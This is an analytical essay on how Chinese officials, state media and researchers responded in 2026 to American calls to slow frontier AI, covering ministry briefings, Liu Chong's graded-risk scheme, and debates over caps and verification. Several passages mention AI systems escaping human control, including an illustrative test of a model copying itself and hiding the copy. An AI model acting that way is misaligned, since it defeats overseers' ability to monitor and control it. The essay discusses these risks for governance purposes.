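At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage would endanger American national security. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, contains Guo's three-sentence reply. He said that AI matters for the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive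 development". He warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good governance and help nobody.

Guo did not mention slowing down, although NDTV Profit reported his remarks as China pushing back against a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times headline presented them as a reply to calls to curb China. The English version in the state newspaper Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, translates his warning as one against "spreading threat narratives" rather than fear-mongering. Chinese spokesmen often complain about a "China threat" narrative, and half of the Reuters question was about that. Guo was probably objecting to Amodei's picture of China at least as much as to his fears about AI.

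Relations between the United States and China were already tense that week. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless.

Guo's reply was also routine, except for its last sentence. On 16 July, when asked whether China used the Shanghai conference to seek dominance, his colleague Lin Jian had already told reporters that AI "bears on the well-being of all humanity" and should be open, inclusive and "for good and for all", according to the ministry's transcript.

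In a written follow-up on 15 September, Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate on the previous day's reply and to explain how China assessed the risk that AI could help produce biological weapons. According to that day's transcript, Guo merely "noted" the remarks of some in the American AI industry. The Chinese text printed by Yicai shows that he then repeated, almost word for word, Xi's July sentence tying measures against loss of control to the speed of AI.

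Amodei wanted developers to slow down until safeguards caught up. Guo took the speed of AI as given and offered only faster safeguards, though a government could also slow AI development down. On biological weapons, he promised to prevent "abuse and misuse" and pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before.

He was more direct about who should decide. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he said in the part of his answer that ETV Bharat quotes, and he wanted the UN to be the main channel. This was the clearest objection by any Chinese official to Amodei's plan, which would begin with American companies admitting evaluators and coordinating among themselves.

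The table lists the ministry's main remarks on AI around the time of the debate. The last two rows come from The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*.

| Date (2026) | Spokesperson | Occasion | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Lin Jian | Question about China's aims at the Shanghai conference | Hold "the bottom line of security"; no "technological blockade" |
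| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | Reuters question about the calls to slow down | Fear-mongering and confrontation hamper governance |
| 15 September | Guo Jiakun | Bloomberg's written follow-up | Strengthen safeguards promptly; no country or company can solve this alone |
| 28 September | Guo Jiakun | Question about the new dialogue with Washington | Talks are an "important pathway" to AI for good and for all |
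| 16 November | Mao Ning | Regular briefing | No political or ideological divisions in AI |

None of these remarks mentions a pause, a red line or a ban. Guo did not reject a slowdown on 14 September, although Reuters gave him a clear opportunity to. This is weak evidence that Beijing wanted to keep the option, because spokesmen avoid commitments of every kind.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who outranks any spokesman, published an essay on AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen ranked threats to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first, and cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction. According to the Associated Press, he wanted faster work on a system to prevent and manage the security risks of AI, and global cooperation that would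 keep any one country from monopolizing the technology.

The state press was harsher than the officials. On the same Sunday, the Global Times published an editorial dismissing Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The paper belongs to the Party's publishing group and is often more combative than the ministry, so its editorials are better evidence of the mood in Beijing than of policy.

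### Chinese scientists who want a ban, and some who don't

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both work at Tsinghua University, which the state funds and supervises, so they depend on official goodwill, but neither seems to have suffered for signing. That suggests officials did not consider a ban a forbidden subject, though it does not show that they favored one.

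In February 2026 the Party's own press published an argument for slowing down. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, and explained why safety should come first. China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and an editor's note introducing the letter that calls for a temporary prohibition. China Daily added its usual disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own, but its editors probably would not have chosen that subtitle if the leadership had decided that a ban was an American trick to hold China back.

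State media have also published the opposite view. In August 2025 Qi Guojun, a professor at Westlake University, argued that there was not enough evidence that AI would develop self-awareness and that such ideas were largely science fiction (China Daily's *Openness and cooperation key for AI development* (2025)). Less than a month later, a framework from TC260, a state committee, said that self-awareness could not be ruled out and that a self-aware system might try to break free of human control.

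Other prominent figures take positions somewhere in between. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, gave *People's Daily* an interview about AI risk at the end of July 2026. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, the interview's title referred to AI's challenge to human subjectivity (人主体性), a concern that a ban on superintelligence would only partly address. His colleague Xiao Qian wrote an essay for *Foreign Policy* that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy posted in Chinese. She writes that Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie, the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, have begun to talk publicly about artificial general intelligence, stressing safety assessment and responsible deployment. She sees a consensus forming that resembles the American one. But she does not report either man asking for a slower pace, and a developer can support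 safety assessments and still train models as fast as its chips allow.

### Liu Chong's alternative to red lines

The most concrete Chinese answer to the red-line campaign came from Liu Chong, who directs the center for research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). CICIR is a research institute with links to the Ministry of State Security. The Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, reported Liu's proposal on 30 September 2026, days after Xi's summit with Trump at the White House.

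Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of abstract red lines, he wants a dynamic system in which the response grows with the risk. To build one, the two countries would first need a shared vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers all understand. He gives three things it would have to settle:

- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy;
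- which kinds of model behavior count as a security incident;
- when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training.

The last item is unusual because Chinese officials never speak of stopping training. Liu's scheme might work as follows, though these levels are illustrative and not his own. Evaluators test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. If it succeeds only with a person's help, the developer reports the result. If it sometimes succeeds alone, the developer slows training and adds monitoring. If it succeeds and hides the copy, the developer stops training.

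Chinese officials already use graded warnings for floods and storms, with four colors rising from blue to red, and some American AI companies use graded levels in their safety policies. Liu's objection to fixed lines is reasonable. For example, a line drawn at a certain amount of computing power no longer marks the same level of capability once engineers learn to train an equally capable model with less.

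But a graded scale needs more thresholds than a red line, because somebody has to decide where each level begins. It is also easier to weaken. A government that does not want to stop its leading laboratory can argue that a worrying test result belongs one level lower, whereas everyone can see when a country has crossed a fixed line. Liu's scheme would need a referee whom both governments accept, and Newspim's account does not include one.

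Liu says China and the United States would not need to adopt the same industrial policies or share core technology and model parameters. He argues that American companies should disclose risks first, because most of their best models are closed, and a few leading firms should not decide the direction of AI governance. He also wants both countries to maintain a minimum of risk management however fierce their competition becomes.

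His colleague Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more willing to use the language that Liu avoids. In an article for HK01, she writes that healthy competition should have a multilateral framework to "cap" its intensity or draw "red lines" (紅線). She would also limit military uses and stop countries from cutting each other's supply chains. Her cap applies to the intensity of competition, not to how powerful models become, so Chinese negotiators could accept it without restraining any laboratory.

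Neither researcher speaks for the government, but CICIR advises it, and Liu's shared definitions would suit the new dialogue with Washington. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Liu's list would be a starting point for that threshold. By early December, no official Chinese text appeared to have adopted his scale.

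### The argument that China is preparing for limits

MIRI, a California research institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) compiles the statements by Xi and other senior figures that are most favorable to this goal. In one of them, a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, first-ranking vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared "reckless competition among countries" on AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and offered to help write "robust rules" under the UN. Ding seems to have come closer to the argument for slowing down than any other senior Chinese official, because he described the race itself as the danger.

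Beijing was already using very strong language about AI risk abroad more than three years ago, although people who cite such quotations usually argue that its warnings are getting stronger. In a July 2023 speech to the Security Council, which is in MIRI's own collection, Ambassador Zhang Jun warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". No limit on frontier models followed. Six months after Ding's warning, an Action Plan dropped the demand for human control. The change since 2023 is that Xi himself now speaks of loss of control, and he raised the risk of technology getting out of control with the Politburo before he raised it with foreigners.

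A better, institutional argument rests on Sheehan and Singer's forecast that China will quickly turn TC260's framework into binding standards. If they are right, it matters which risks the framework names. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that version 3.0 warns of a possible "self-accelerating" trend in AI. The American employees and executives who want to slow down fear the same thing, a cycle in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

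The early history of TC260's chatbot rules counts against this argument, because deception and biological weapons dropped out before the rules became a national standard. The warning about self-acceleration might drop out too. A standard requiring developers to measure how much of their research AI already does would be a sign that the warning had been kept.

The argument that Beijing would limit superintelligence to protect the Party's control is the hardest for skeptics to dismiss, because it does not depend on good intentions. A party that tolerates no rival center of power has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Yet Chen Yixin, whose job is to protect the Party from such threats, put deepfakes and cyberattacks at the top of his list. Concern about deepfakes leads to labeling rules and content checks, which China already has. The Party's interest in control could even push Beijing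 to build the most powerful system first, so that a foreign company could not.

### The argument that it is diplomacy

Skeptics' simpler argument is that in three years of documents, Beijing has never set a safety threshold for frontier AI. That is true, and the omission is harder to excuse because the draft export rules show that Chinese ministries can write a figure such as 10^26 computing operations into a rule when they want to protect technology. But the missing threshold is not enough to tell whether Beijing is insincere or undecided. The American federal government has had no mandatory safety threshold for frontier models since Trump revoked Biden's order, and few people conclude that its interest in AI safety is purely for show.

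The argument that development always comes first in Beijing is too strong. Chinese plans are mostly about growth, and Guo's "equal emphasis on development and security" has to compete with them, but the Party clearly will slow a strategic industry for something it cares about. Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023, when Chinese companies were desperate to answer ChatGPT, but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Beijing held back its leading product for five months because it worried about what the chatbot would say. It has not yet accepted a comparable delay to avoid the dangers that Amodei describes.

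Beijing could be sincere about AI safety and still complain about chip controls, since any country would resist a limit that only it had to bear. Many Americans, however, see those complaints as the real purpose of its safety diplomacy. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese side of the problem, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

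China has also turned down chips. In the summer of 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling China a processor designed to comply with US export controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. This response makes more sense if Beijing wants independence from American suppliers than if its talk of safety is mainly a way to get chips. Independence would also remove foreigners' main means of enforcing a cap on training.

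Some Chinese scholars describe China's appeal to developing countries bluntly. *China's AI Strategy*, by the academic Di Dongsheng, advises using "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" (as translated by the newsletter Sinification) to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is not an official, but his advice would explain the training places, the open models and the new organization in Shanghai without any reference to risk.

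The draft export rules fit this explanation badly, because their licenses would burden the countries that Beijing is courting. A government that cared only about spreading its technology would not have drafted such rules. Diplomacy still shapes the details, since members of the Shanghai organization are promised easier treatment.

Both readings remain plausible after these tests, though in narrower forms. The evidence for preparation is strongest where the Party's own authority is at stake and weak on the training of frontier models. Diplomacy explains the texts written for foreigners much better than it explains Xi's remarks to the Politburo or domestic work on standards.

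### Would a ban hand China the lead?

On 13 September, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Many opponents of a pause or a ban similarly argue that if American laboratories stop, Chinese ones will overtake them.

Both 2025 texts would bind every country. The argument works without further assumptions against a pause by the United States alone, but against a mutual ban it also depends on China refusing to join, or joining and cheating undetected.

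The United States could lose its lead even if both countries obeyed a limit on AI training. Suppose the two governments capped training runs at 10^27 computing operations and American companies had already reached the cap. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest released Chinese model used about 2 × 10^25, so Chinese companies could grow their training runs fiftyfold before they had to stop. They would catch up on computing power but could not get ahead without breaking the rule. Americans who want to keep a lead therefore have a good reason to dislike such a cap, though it is not the reason they usually give.

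This ought to make a cap attractive to Beijing, so it is a little surprising that Beijing has not proposed one. One possible explanation comes from Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation (VOA). A country that expects to pass its rival has less use for a rule that stops both at the same point. Chinese officials may also fear a limit that freezes each country where it stands. That would lock in the American lead, and a Chinese opponent of a ban could make Trump's argument in reverse.

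Official statements partly support the premise that China would refuse to slow down. Xi has told the Politburo since 2018 to gain the initiative in technological competition. Officials insist on consensus, which would let China decline any particular rule. The government also has not objected when Chinese companies announce larger ambitions. In September 2025, two days after the red-line campaign began in New York, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the eventual goal of AI development was artificial superintelligence.

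Other statements undercut it. No national plan appears to set superintelligence as a goal for the state, and the "AI+" initiative aims to spread existing technology through the economy. Xi also demands that AI always remain under human control, and TC260 accepts that a future system might try to escape it. Together, these positions imply that nobody should build such a system until there is a way to control it, which is very close to what Yao and Zhang signed. But no official seems to have drawn that conclusion in public, and Xi's phrase can also mean that engineers should build the system and solve the control problem along the way.

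Thorbecke thinks Beijing probably won't agree to a pause that Washington mandates. This seems plausible given how Guo answered a proposal from a single American company, but Beijing might respond differently to a negotiated pause. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wants the two governments to find out. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns, which resembles Liu's order of work.

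Cheating is the more serious worry, and official statements do little to relieve it, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promises as one that did not. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which was much easier because the treaty had no inspectors. China's record on nuclear testing is less clear. It has announced no test since 1996, but it never ratified the test ban, and American officials have accused it of small secret explosions, which it denies. Seismic stations around the world provide some evidence for judging that dispute. No similar network monitors training runs, and no Chinese official has publicly offered to let foreigners look inside a data center.
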